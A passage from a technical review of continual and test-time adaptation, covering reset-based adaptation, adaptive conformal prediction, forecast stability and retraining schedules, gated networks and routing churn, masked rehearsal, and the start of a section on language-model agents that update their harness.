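| with a full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| with adaptive and selective reset | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The reported 44.12% improvement over the previous best on the hard runs is relative. Accuracy rose from 15.41% to 22.21%, or 6.8 percentage points, and the model still misclassifies nearly four in five images. On the easy and medium runs, the gains over ROID with periodic resets were 1.7 and 2.8 points, respectively.

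The timing and scope of resets account for most of the gain. On a single set of runs at the hard level, the complete method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets came at a fixed interval, 16.0% when every reset covered all layers, and 20.2% without the recovery penalty. When four kinds of damage recurred 20 times, ROID with full resets scored about 36% on both the first and last visits. With the adaptive method, its score rose from 36% to 43% because the model kept what it had learned on earlier visits.

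The method takes 0.200 seconds per batch, against 0.125 for ROID alone. The researchers chose its settings on 5% of one of the hard runs, and such tuning needs labels. They used the same settings on all the other tests, where the method still did well, but its margin on the hard runs may be somewhat inflated.

Part of the evidence for using concentration as a warning sign is its correlation with accuracy, which the researchers report as 0.88 (presumably in magnitude, since accuracy should fall as concentration rises). They measured it on the hard runs with EATA's filters alone, a method they chose because it collapses so clearly. The measurements therefore cover the model both while it works and after it collapses, and almost any symptom of collapse would correlate with accuracy over that range. The correlation also does not show that concentration rises before accuracy falls. Better evidence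 that the signal comes in time is that resets triggered by concentration outperform resets at fixed intervals.

The trigger also produces false alarms. Once the running average has settled, any batch whose predictions are slightly more concentrated than usual sets off a reset, whether or not the model is collapsing. A real flood of spam would narrow a spam filter's predictions just as a collapse does, and without labels the two can't be told apart at first. Lim and colleagues argue that such resets do little harm, since adapting to a batch with lopsided predictions biases the model anyway. In their test on evenly mixed classes, a lower threshold even improved accuracy, despite allowing more false alarms. They did not report how many predictions changed at each reset, which users would notice.

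### A stream without collapse

Models that adapt without resets do not always collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran three methods without resets on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 kinds of damage to small photographs in ten classes. None of the methods collapsed over a stream of 256 batches that cycled through six kinds of damage at full strength. Tent's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise came back after 160 batches of other damage.

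The stream was short, ending after about a quarter of the interval before RDumb's first reset, whereas Tent took some 2,300 updates to fail on ImageNet-C. But the stream's length cannot fully explain the absence of a collapse, because Press and colleagues had run Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without one.

Difficulty matters at least as much. At full strength, the unadapted CIFAR model was right on 56% of images, and recalculating its normalisation raised this to 80%, so most of the labels Tent generated were correct. On the hard CCC runs, the same recalculation reached only 6.8%, so more than nine in ten of the model's own labels would have been wrong from the start. In the smaller spam filter example, the shift likewise corrected itself when predictions were confident and kept growing when they were not.

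The choice of methods explains the rest, because only Tent was really learning during the long stream. One of the other two only recalculated the normalisation, so it had no memory in which errors could build up. EATA differed from it by only 0.09 points on average, probably because of a setting. Guha Majumdar and Saha skipped examples whose similarity to the average prediction was above 0.05. Niu and colleagues had used that value for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, but 0.4 for ten classes. If the average prediction is spread evenly over ten classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 to it, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects nearly everything. With 1,000 classes the similarity is 0.03, and the example passes.

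Even without collapse, adapting to data that had hardly drifted sometimes lowered accuracy. Tent was tested from a fresh start on each of 75 combinations of image damage and strength. It raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average but lowered it in six combinations. In those six, the images were only lightly damaged, mostly by changes in brightness, fog or contrast, and the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time. On slightly brightened images, Tent lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while recalculating the normalisation alone lowered it by 0.8.

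## Forecasting under drift, 2021 to 2026: how often to update

Forecasting models have an advantage over models that adapt without labels because they eventually receive the true value, once customers have used the electricity or bought the goods. But that value arrives late, and each update may change a forecast that someone has already planned around. An operator must therefore decide how often to update and how strongly each new error should change the forecasts.

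### Prediction intervals that adapt

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such ranges from a model's past errors. If 90% of recent forecasts were off by less than 5 units, the next interval extends 5 units on either side of the forecast. The method relies on future errors resembling past ones, and drift breaks that assumption.

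Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and α(t) the miss rate the method uses to set the interval at step t. The rule is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · [α − err(t)]

where err(t) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it slightly, which narrows the interval. γ is the step size.

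Suppose past errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% interval extends 1.64 on either side of the forecast. The next two outcomes fall outside the interval, and the two after that fall inside it.

| Latest outcome | α(t) with γ = 0.005 | Interval extends | α(t) with γ = 0.05 | Interval extends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1000 | ±1.64 | 0.100 | ±1.64 |
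| Miss | 0.0955 | ±1.67 | 0.055 | ±1.92 |
| Miss | 0.0910 | ±1.69 | 0.010 | ±2.58 |
| Hit | 0.0915 | ±1.69 | 0.015 | ±2.43 |
| Hit | 0.0920 | ±1.68 | 0.020 | ±2.33 |

If the errors have become 1.5 times as large, the original interval misses 27% of the time, and the correct interval is ±2.47. On average, the larger step size halves the excess misses within about eight forecasts, while the smaller one takes about 80. If the two misses were bad luck, the larger step size has widened the interval unnecessarily. In a long calm period, the interval typically varies between ±1.58 and ±1.72 with the smaller step size, and between ±1.44 and ±1.96 with the larger one. Three misses in a row at the start would push α(t) below zero with the larger step size, making the interval infinitely wide.

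Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

[max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ] / (γT)

The proof relies on α(t) staying between −γ and 1 + γ. When α(t) is below 0, the interval is infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit, which raises α(t). When α(t) is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss, which lowers it. The total change in α(t) is γ times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses, so that gap is also bounded. If α(t) starts at 0.1, the gap is at most 181 misses with γ = 0.005 and 19 with γ = 0.05, however long the stream. Over 1,000 forecasts, this keeps the miss rate within about 18 and 1.9 percentage points of its target, respectively.

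Large steps seem better under this bound, but it does not account for the width of the intervals. A method that gave an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would achieve 90% coverage on average and be useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the stream as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction.

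Gibbs and Candès find that the best γ grows with the square root of the change in the ideal α(t), much like the best step size for an adaptive filter. They used γ = 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of stock prices, and coverage averaged over 500 trading days stayed within the range expected from chance. Intervals with a fixed α failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. They feature four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Replacing the latest outcome with a weighted average of recent ones made α(t) smoother and otherwise changed little.

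Later methods tune the step size γ because performance depends heavily on it, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes. AgACI and DtACI run several copies with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well, as engineers do with adaptive filters. Gibbs and Candès introduced DtACI in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). SF-OGD scales each step by the size of past corrections, and SAOCP combines learners that start at different times, so some use only recent data. With these methods, users no longer have to pick one γ, but DtACI users still have to choose how quickly the weights shift between copies.

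### Forecasts that keep changing

The forecast for a given date can also change each time it is made. A retailer might forecast sales of 100 units for the week before Christmas, revise that to 120 a week later, and then revise it to 95. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, calls consistency between such forecasts vertical stability, which is distinct from smoothness across future dates. Frequent revisions force planners to change orders and staffing, and people lose trust in the system.

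A common measure of instability takes every date that two successive forecasts both cover and averages

200 · |new − old| / (|new| + |old|)

A change in the forecast from 100 to 120 gives 200 · 20/220, or about 18%. Like churn, the measure can be computed without the true values. Zanotti adds a similar measure of how far the limits of a prediction interval move.

Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke put instability directly into the training loss of N-BEATS, a neural forecasting network. A simple case shows what such a penalty does. Let p be the previous forecast, e the forecast that the newest data support, and f the one the model issues. Minimising

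(f − e)² + λ · (f − p)²

gives f = (e + λp)/(1 + λ). With p = 100, e = 120 and λ = 1, the model forecasts 110. The penalty shrinks the revision by a factor of 1 + λ and, like distillation, causes lag when the change is real. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues instead blend forecasts after training, which works with any model and has the same effect in this simple case. Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, in *Forking-Sequences*, present another training method for reducing volatility, developed at Amazon.

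### Answers that arrive late

A forecast for the next 24 hours cannot be scored in full until a day later. Early tests of deep networks that update online did not account for this delay. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced one such network, FSNet, which adjusts its layers to recent errors and stores adjustments for patterns that may return. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, showed that the usual test for FSNet and its successors trained a model on the true values of one window, then scored it on a window that started one step later. For a 24-step forecast, the model had already trained on 23 of the 24 values it was scored on.

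In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) updated three models on five datasets, either with all the true values available immediately or only after the forecast period had passed. The squared error was 107% higher on average with the realistic delay. The delay also changed which model performed best. On hourly data from electricity transformers, forecasting 24 hours ahead, OneNet (a combination of two networks) had an error of 0.53 and PatchTST 1.66 without the delay. With the delay, OneNet's error was 2.97 and PatchTST's 2.09.

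Without the leak, updating a model can do worse than leaving it alone. Lau and colleagues compared three options on forecasts 24 steps ahead, using squared error, where lower is better.

| Data and model | Frozen | Updated on each delayed answer | Lau and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, DLinear | 14.7 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Electricity use, PatchTST | 16.6 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Transformer load, DLinear | 2.27 | 3.04 | 1.70 |
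| Transformer load, PatchTST | 5.21 | 2.76 | 1.93 |
| Road traffic, DLinear | 0.65 | 1.19 | 0.61 |
| Road traffic, PatchTST | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Across three models and three forecast lengths on these datasets, plain updating beat the frozen model in 21 of 27 cases and lost in the other six. In two of those six, the updates diverged, with errors above 10¹⁵. *Act Now* (2024) also reports that online updating may damage forecasts once the leak is gone. The frozen models had trained on only the first fifth of each dataset, so part of the gain from updating may come from seeing more data, not from following drift.

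Lau and colleagues' method rehearses recent examples whose true values are all known. It also trains a small correction network on the newest true value, using the main model's forecasts in place of the values still to come. Rehearsal supplied most of the gain. On the electricity data, rehearsal alone cut DLinear's error from 14.7 to 5.0, while the correction network alone cut it only to 13.5. The correction network reacted faster to sudden changes, but its forecasts varied widely between training runs even when the series followed a regular cycle. Rehearsal gave steadier forecasts that could be out of date after a change.

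Rehearsing more often did not reliably help. When PatchTST forecast the transformer data 48 steps ahead, its error was 9.96 with one rehearsal for every three new values, 3.91 with one per value and 4.44 with three per value. On road traffic, its error stayed between 0.446 and 0.456 across the rehearsal rates tested. The researchers recommend about one rehearsal per new value.

A model that learns only from complete 24-hour answers is always at least a day behind, however often it updates. To compensate for this delay, Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, compares the current input with the latest example that has a full answer, estimates how much conditions have changed, and adjusts the model before it forecasts. This lowered the error by 21.9% on average compared with models that did not adapt. The method depends on drift showing in the inputs, so it would probably miss a change that affects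 only the answers. *Unmix Drift* (2026) builds on this approach by estimating drift separately for different components of the series. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) reports that several methods that attach small adapters to a trained forecaster had also used future answers, and it compares them again without the leak.

### Retraining often or rarely

Many companies retrain on a schedule instead of updating online. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested how often global models, which learn from thousands of series at once, need retraining. The data were daily sales of 28,298 Walmart products and weekly sales of 15,053 products sold online. Zanotti used ten kinds of model to forecast a full year, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none.

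Even without retraining, point forecast errors rose by less than 5% for nearly all models, and on the weekly data some retraining schedules beat retraining every week. Prediction intervals depended more on fresh data and became up to 5 or 6% worse. Retraining monthly often cut computing time by 75%, though the neural networks saved much less on the daily data. Zanotti notes that demand in both datasets was stable, without significant drift. The results therefore show that frequent retraining is wasteful when little changes, but they don't show how long a model can go without retraining when the data drift.

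The companion study of forecast stability adds a third dataset. When global models were retrained less often, most of them produced successive forecasts that agreed as closely as before or more closely. Accuracy and stability therefore hardly conflicted for the global models. Two traditional methods that fit a separate model to each series, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, gave steadier but less accurate forecasts when retrained less often. A single series has few data points, so each new one can be very informative about the current level of sales, whereas a global model estimates patterns that thousands of series share.

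A retraining schedule controls only part of the instability in forecasts. Even a model that is never retrained revises its forecast for Christmas week when it receives last week's sales as an input. Those revisions reflect new information about demand, while revisions from refitting also include the random differences between training runs that cause churn in classifiers.

### Updating only when a detector fires

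A schedule triggers updates whether or not anything has changed. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) forecasts the load on cloud computers with a network that is updated only when its recent errors rise. A detector compares the average of the last 20 errors with the average error on validation data from before deployment. If the recent average is higher, the model takes one training step and the detector starts a new window.

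On records from Alibaba's machines, without artificial drift, the frozen model had an average error of 0.1652. Updating at every step lowered it to 0.1588. AdaptLSTM updated at 35 of 301 steps and reached 0.1629, so it kept 35.9% of the gain with 11.6% of the updates. In a timed test with artificial drift, it saved proportionally less time because each of its updates took over four times as long as an ordinary one. Its 37 updates took 1.51 seconds in total, against 2.74 seconds for 300 ordinary ones.

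The second dataset, from Alibaba's software containers, barely drifted. The detector never fired, so AdaptLSTM's error stayed at the frozen model's 0.0312. Updating at every step cut the error to 0.0139. Miao and colleagues regard the lack of updates as appropriate for a stable period, but the detector only checks whether the model has become worse than it was at launch, and a model can have much left to learn without getting worse. Running a second copy in the background that always updates would reveal such a gain, but it would use up the computation that the detector saves.

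The detector did not clearly beat a simple schedule either. The researchers added four kinds of artificial drift to the machine records and also tried updating at every eighth step, which takes 37 updates. The schedule had lower error under gradual, recurring and mixed drift, while AdaptLSTM, with 36 to 42 updates, had lower error only under sudden drift. On the container records, where the artificial drift harmed the forecasts far more, AdaptLSTM had lower error under all four kinds. Timing therefore seems to matter most when changes are large, which are also the easiest to detect.

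The size of the gain from constant updating is uncertain. Each forecast covers four minutes, and the algorithm trains on the actual values for all four before making the next forecast. If forecasts were a minute apart, as in the researchers' cost estimate, the algorithm would be training on values that were not yet available, which is the same leak that Lau and colleagues found.

### What a limit on updates costs

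Theory gives the worst case. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Minimax Regret of Switching-Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, study a learner that makes T decisions but may change its model fewer than K times. The losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped or flat, and the learner sees each loss function after deciding. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that the smallest regret any method can guarantee grows as

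T / √K

A simple method achieves this rate by keeping the model fixed for each block of T/K rounds, then updating it once from the block's combined feedback. Each block acts like a single round with losses T/K times as large. Ordinary online learning over K rounds has regret of about √K, so this method's regret is about √K · T/K = T/√K.

With T = 10,000 rounds, K = 100 updates and linear losses between −1 and 1, the model stays fixed for 100 rounds at a time, and the guaranteed regret is 10,000/√100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round. No method can guarantee less for models with at least two parameters, because the lower and upper bounds are equal. A learner that can update every round could guarantee 100, or 0.01 per round. Updating 100 times less often therefore makes the worst-case regret ten times as large. Halving the regret from 1,000 to 500 takes four times as many updates.

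The worst case requires an opponent that watches the learner. Whenever the learner changes its model, the opponent picks a new loss that the model handles no better than average, and repeats it until the next change. Some real opponents, such as spammers, come close to this. A spammer can test messages against a filter until one gets through, then send it until the filter updates, but electricity demand does not respond to when a forecaster updates the model.

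If the data do not drift and examples are independent, a few updates are enough. A learner that updates after 1, 2, 4, 8 examples and so on makes only 14 updates in 10,000 rounds. Its model has always been trained on at least half the data so far, so its estimation error is at most about 1.4 times that of a learner that updates every round.

Infrequent updates also add much less error under slow drift than in the worst case. In the earlier sliding-window example, where the true value moves by at most 0.00001 per example, the best window held 1,360 examples and had an error of 0.041. Serving a snapshot of that window's average for 100 examples at a time adds at most 0.001 to the error. It also makes the predictions steadier, because many of the small changes between snapshots would have cancelled out. In a calm period, the prediction's total movement, up and down, falls to about a tenth of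 what it would be with an update after every example.

A sudden change adds more error, but here too, updating more often would remove only part of the lag. The next snapshot comes on average 50 examples after a change at a random moment, whereas the window itself needs 680 new examples to absorb half of the change.

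## Separating what adapts from what stays fixed, 2026: gates, routing and protected parameters

Limiting updates controls when a model changes, but each update can still change any of its answers because different examples use the same weights. If this sharing causes much of the volatility, updating only part of the model should cause less volatility.

Many online forecasters freeze the main model and update only its last layer, or small added networks called adapters. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) gives the usual reason, that updates are more stable when fewer parameters change. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that updates only the smallest weights in each layer, on the assumption that the large ones store most of what the model has learned. If it updates too few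 weights, the model may be unable to follow a new pattern of demand.

But the number of parameters that change is a poor guide to volatility, which depends on how many predictions those parameters affect. The spam filter that learned from its own guesses adapted a single parameter, which changed the score of every email. Tent changes less than 1% of a network's parameters and can still collapse.

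### Well-defined predictions and steady predictions

Choi (2026), in *Learning-Inference Concurrency in DynamicGate-MLP*, argues that a network can safely learn while in use if it has gates. A gate sets how much a hidden unit contributes to the answer for each input. The gates have their own parameters, θ, separate from the weights W that compute the answer. Choi calls a prediction well-defined if a single parameter state (W, θ) produces it, and holds that predictions from an ordinary "dense" network, which uses every unit for every input, lose this property when the network learns during use.

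The proof is short when only the gates adapt. The network answers each input with its current parameters and changes the gates only afterwards, so each answer comes from one valid snapshot and the next answer comes from another.

The argument does not require gates, because an LMS filter and a dense network that predicts before it updates also meet the definition. The definition does not limit how much successive snapshots can differ. If a spam filter delivers a newsletter on Monday, blocks it on Tuesday and delivers it again on Wednesday, all three predictions are well defined. A prediction is steady if successive snapshots agree on it, and churn measures whether they do.

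When a system mixes parameters from different moments, its predictions no longer come from one well-defined model. *Monolith* (2022) describes a ByteDance recommendation system that does this deliberately. Its engineers refresh the "sparse" parameters, which are table entries for individual users and items, more often than the shared "dense" weights. A recommendation can thus combine parameters that never existed together in training, yet the engineers saw no conspicuous loss. *High-Performance Distributed ML at Scale through Parameter Server Consistency Models* (2014) similarly argues that training can still converge when machines read inconsistent parameters, as long as the inconsistency is controlled.

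### Serving from a separate copy

Choi also describes a system with two copies of the parameters. One copy stays fixed and serves predictions while the other trains, and the system periodically copies the trained parameters into the serving copy. As with any snapshot, the answers change only at these updates, and all at once.

In large recommendation systems, this separation can make predictions less accurate. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that more than 10% of the table entries in a ByteDance system change within ten minutes of training. Sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte table over a 100-gigabit network takes over 26 minutes, so the serving copy is always behind. In their data, accuracy fell quickly between refreshes and rose sharply after each one.

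They use idle processors in the serving machines to train compact corrections to the tables. This halved the overhead of updating compared with sending changed parameters, and accuracy was 0.04 to 0.24% higher. The lag shrinks because the model that serves users now changes continually, which gives up part of the separation.

Refreshing more often also slows serving. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) studies a small model that drafts the next words for a larger language model to check. After an abrupt change in the kind of request, refreshing the serving copy every 48 requests restored draft quality fastest but gave the lowest throughput, because each refresh disrupts serving. Refreshing every 80 requests restored quality almost as well and gave the highest throughput.

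### Hard, soft and annealed gates

Serving from a copy delays changes. Choi's gates are meant to limit them, by letting each input use only part of the network. Their design comes from an earlier paper, Choi's *DynamicGate-MLP* (2026). A small network gives each hidden unit a score z, which becomes a probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ))

where τ is called the temperature. A soft gate multiplies the unit's output by p. A hard gate lets the output through unchanged if p exceeds a threshold and blocks it otherwise. An annealed gate starts soft and gradually becomes hard.

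Suppose τ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If an update raises a score from 1 to 2, a soft gate opens from 73% to 88%, while a hard gate stays open. If the score rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the soft gate moves only from 48% to 52%, but the hard gate switches from closed to open. Every update to the score therefore moves a soft gate a little, but it switches a hard gate only if the soft gate's value crosses 0.5.

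Choi compared these gates with two mixtures of experts, networks in which a router distributes each input among several smaller networks called experts. One mixture sends each input to a single expert, and the other combines the outputs of all the experts. Choi trained each model on clean data and then ran it on drifted data in one of four modes: no updates, updates only to the gates or router, updates only to weights that contribute little to the current input, or both kinds of update.

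The last column of the table gives the lowest churn the accuracies allow, which is the change in accuracy, and the highest, which is the sum of the two error rates.

| Design | What adapts | Accuracy on drifted data | Change on clean data | Reported flip rate | Churn that the accuracies allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gates | Weights | 43.3 → 74.7% | −5.1 points | 8.5% | 31–82% |
| Hard gates | Both | 43.3 → 76.2% | −5.5 | 7.0% | 33–80% |
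| Soft gates | Gates | 27.7 → 78.3% | −17.3 | 98.2% | 51–94% |
| Soft gates | Weights | 27.7 → 80.7% | −15.7 | 98.2% | 53–92% |
| Soft gates | Both | 27.7 → 83.7% | −8.1 | 94.5% | 56–89% |
| Annealed gates | Gates | 29.2 → 72.9% | −16.9 | 71.4% | 44–98% |
| Annealed gates | Weights | 29.2 → 80.2% | −12.9 | 69.4% | 51–91% |
| Annealed gates | Both | 29.2 → 83.6% | −5.8 | 70.2% | 54–87% |
| Mixture, one expert | Both | 31.0 → 83.7% | −5.7 | 49.0% | 53–85% |
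| Mixture, blended | Router | 45.5 → 51.0% | −0.3 | 44.7% | 5–100% |
| Mixture, blended | Both | 45.5 → 84.6% | −8.2 | 49.1% | 39–70% |

Soft gates recovered 51 to 56 points and hard gates 31 to 33. Choi concludes that strong recovery can come with very volatile predictions, and that operators who need stability should prefer hard gates. That conclusion depends on what the flip rate measures.

### What the flip rate measures

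In one place, Choi defines the flip rate as churn, the share of examples whose predicted class changes after adaptation. In another, it is how often routing decisions change, where routing determines which units or experts an input uses.

Under the first definition, six of the eleven rows are impossible if Choi measured flips and accuracy on the same examples. Accuracy rose by 31 points with hard gates, which cannot happen if only 8.5% of predictions change. The mixture that uses one expert gained 53 points with a flip rate of 49%, which is also too low. In the three rows for soft gates, the flip rates are too high because they exceed the highest possible churn.

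The flip rates can't be churn on clean data either. Soft-gated networks were right on about 96% of clean images before adapting their gates and about 79% afterward, so at most about 25% of their predictions could have changed. Choi also reports no flip rate for the dense network because it has no routing, although one could count its changed predictions. The flip rate almost certainly measures changes in routing.

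An input can take a different path and get the same answer, or take the same path and get a different answer because the weights on it have changed. The true churn was between 33% and 80% for hard gates with both parts adapting, and between 56% and 89% for soft gates. These ranges overlap, so the experiment does not show which design had steadier predictions.

More frequent routing changes did not go with higher final accuracy either. In a separate run of the same eleven combinations, reported in another of Choi's tables, flip rate and accuracy after adaptation had a correlation of 0.04. In the table above, flip rate correlates with the points recovered at 0.61, but soft gates had more to recover because they started at 28% accuracy and hard gates at 43%. The mixture with one expert reached the same accuracy as soft gates with about half their flip rate and a third of their computation. Choi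 calls the relation complex and says frequent routing changes can be part of successful adaptation.

Hard gates may also flip rarely partly because they are hard to train. A gate that is either open or closed passes back no gradient, so training has no signal for which way to adjust it. In a further run where only the gates adapted, accuracy with hard gates rose only from 34.0% to 34.2%. Choi suggests adding a common workaround, described in Choi's earlier paper, that uses the hard gate to compute the output and the soft gate's slope to compute the gradient.

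### What survives of the experiment

The loss on clean data doesn't depend on the flip rate. Soft-gated networks lost 17.3 points on clean images when only their gates adapted. The correct answers for those images had not changed, so this was forgetting.

The loss depended on what adapted as well as on the kind of gate. When only the gates adapted, the loss was 17.3 points with soft gates and 16.9 with annealed gates. When the weights adapted too, it fell to 8.1 and 5.8 points, while the flip rates hardly changed. Adapting only the gates did more damage even though it changed only about 66,000 parameters, a quarter of the total. Nearly every prediction passes through the gates.

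Choi's experiment is small. Choi does not name the dataset, but the parameter counts fit a network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and ten outputs, the usual size for small images of handwritten digits. Results also vary between runs, as annealed gates that adapted alone reached 72.9% in one table and about 62% in two others. Choi never adapted the dense network, so the results don't show whether gates cause less forgetting than an ordinary update would.

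Where stability matters most, as in medicine, Choi advises limiting the learning rate and the frequency of updates, or validating snapshots before they go live. For soft gates, Choi suggests penalising changes in routing, updating the gates cautiously and annealing them. Choi tested only annealing. When both parts adapted, annealed gates lost 2.2 points less on clean data than soft gates, with the same final accuracy.

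### Frozen parts can still give new answers

In the table, adapting only the weights with soft gates gave a flip rate of 98.2%. If the flip rate measures routing, this looks odd, because the gates' own parameters stayed fixed. But the gates take their input from the network's hidden activity, so changed weights can alter what a frozen gate receives. *GRIP* (2026), a paper on removing chosen knowledge from language models, reports the same effect in a mixture of experts, where freezing the router's weights doesn't freeze its choices because the layers before it keep changing.

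Changes to the router alone can also reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. *SAME* (2026) describes a test in which the router changed while its inputs and the experts stayed fixed. The overlap between old and new routing fell only from 0.933 to 0.927, but accuracy on the first task fell by up to 2.1%.

Adding new experts for new classes also disturbs old answers. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, call this routing drift. If a router gives two experts weights of 70% and 30% for an image, and a new expert gets the same score as the stronger one, the weights become 41%, 18% and 41%. The old experts are unchanged, but they now supply only 59% of the blend, and the rest comes from an expert that never trained on such images. In adaptive resonance, adding a category also leaves old memories intact, but an old input keeps its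 answer if it still matches its own category best.

The method stores the average routing for each old class, with zero for every expert added later. During later training, it generates artificial router inputs that resemble those classes and penalises routing that departs from the stored pattern. After ten groups of new classes, accuracy over all classes was 78.6% with this penalty and 75.2% without it on one image benchmark, and 59.7% with it and 57.9% without it on a harder one. Adding a rule that discourages the router from overloading a few experts with the new classes raised accuracy to 79.4% and 61.8%. These accuracies combine old and new classes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better retention.

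### Rehearsal in silent units

Freezing parts of a network therefore does not guarantee steady predictions. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead identify which weights can change without affecting the current predictions, and write old memories only into those weights.

The network learns handwritten digits two at a time and keeps a memory of 1,000 past images. In each hidden layer, only the 10% of units that respond most strongly to an image stay active, and the others output zero. For every batch of 16 new images, the network makes its predictions, learns from the true labels and then rehearses 16 stored images. During rehearsal, a mask lets a connection between two units change only if at least one of them was silent on all 16 current images.

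Changing the weight between two units has no effect on the output if the sending unit is silent, because it passes on nothing whatever the weight. If only the receiving unit is silent, the change has no effect as long as that unit stays silent. For example, suppose four units have responses of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, and only the two largest stay active. Rehearsal can raise the third response to 1.9 and the layer still outputs 3, 2, 0, 0. At 2.1, the third unit would displace the second.

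Zhang and colleagues add a rule they call rotation, which keeps every unit that was active on one batch inactive on the next. Rehearsal can safely change a unit that cannot fire, however large the change. Rotation also raises the share of units used in rehearsal that are silent for the current images from 20–30% to about 53%.

Masked rehearsal can correct currently inactive weights because the corrections come from other images, which do use those weights. Choi's updates to inactive weights may lack such corrections, since a weight that contributes nothing to an answer receives no correction from that example. The hard-gated networks that gained 31 points this way must have updated weights that did contribute to some answers.

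The table compares the four combinations of mask and rotation. Churn is the share of predictions on the current batch that one rehearsal update changes. The last column gives the average stability gap, the temporary loss on earlier digits when a new pair arrives.

| Design | Churn per rehearsal update | Final accuracy | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and rotation | 0.33% | 91.6% | 1.5 points |
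| Rotation only | 0.62% | 91.5% | 2.3 |
| Mask only | 0.30% | 88.0% | 16.9 |
| Neither | 4.39% | 85.4% | 15.9 |

Rehearsal changes one current prediction in about 19 updates with both rules, compared with about two every three updates with neither. Rotation alone lowers churn to 0.62%, and adding the mask roughly halves that. Almost all the accuracy gain comes from rotation, as does the smaller stability gap.

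Nearly all the remaining churn comes from the output layer, which the researchers let rehearsal update so that the old classes stay calibrated. In one run they masked it as well, and churn fell to 0.001%. When they instead limited rehearsal to the output layer, final accuracy fell to 41.7%.

The guarantee somewhat reduces retention. The lowest accuracy during the stream on all digits seen so far was 66.2% with both rules and 69.7% with rotation alone, because unrestricted rehearsal restores old knowledge faster. An ordinary network that combined rehearsal with distillation on the same schedule did better, with a low of 72.7% and a final accuracy of 93.1%.

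Elastic weight consolidation protects old knowledge during new learning, whereas this mask protects current predictions during rehearsal. When Zhang and colleagues reversed their mask, so that new learning could not change the connections used in the last rehearsal, final accuracy fell to 79.4%. The experiment tried only one simple way of protecting old knowledge and did not test the established methods.

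The churn figures cover only the effect of rehearsal on the current batch. The table omits the effect of the ordinary, unmasked update on the new images, as well as changes to predictions for images outside the batch. On small photographs, a harder task, rehearsal changed 3.6% of current predictions per update even with both rules.

The mask is also less useful in other networks. In a network with the same sparse layers trained by standard backpropagation, the mask lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.7% without rotation, but barely lowered it with rotation. The method needs units that stay silent on every input in the batch. If each unit were active on a random 10% of inputs, only 18.5% of units would be silent throughout a batch of 16. In these experiments 51 to 83% of units were silent, because units specialise and each batch held only two kinds of digit. A language model uses the same weights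 to process every word, so a unit would have to stay silent on every word of a request to meet this condition.

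## Language models and agents that keep learning, 2025 to 2026

Engineers can change what a language model does without changing its weights, by changing the text it reads before answering. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. An agent reads standing instructions called the system prompt, notes from earlier tasks, and written procedures called skills. Engineers call this text and the code that connects it to the model the harness.

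*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes both ways of adapting with one rule:

new (θ, s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the state of its harness, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that updates θ and s. Fine-tuning changes θ. Most agents that learn during use keep θ fixed and change only s, which requires little compute and takes effect at the next request.

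An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because every edit to the harness changes what the model reads. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this as an external form of the stability-plasticity tradeoff.

### Four drifting streams

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that rewrite their own harness in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* The researchers, at the Canadian institute Mila and Google DeepMind, froze the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash and gave it streams of tasks in blocks of 50. After each task, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. It received no signal when the kind of task changed.

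| Stream | Blocks, in order |
|---|---|
| Topic drift | Questions about three databases: motor racing, a programming community, medical records |
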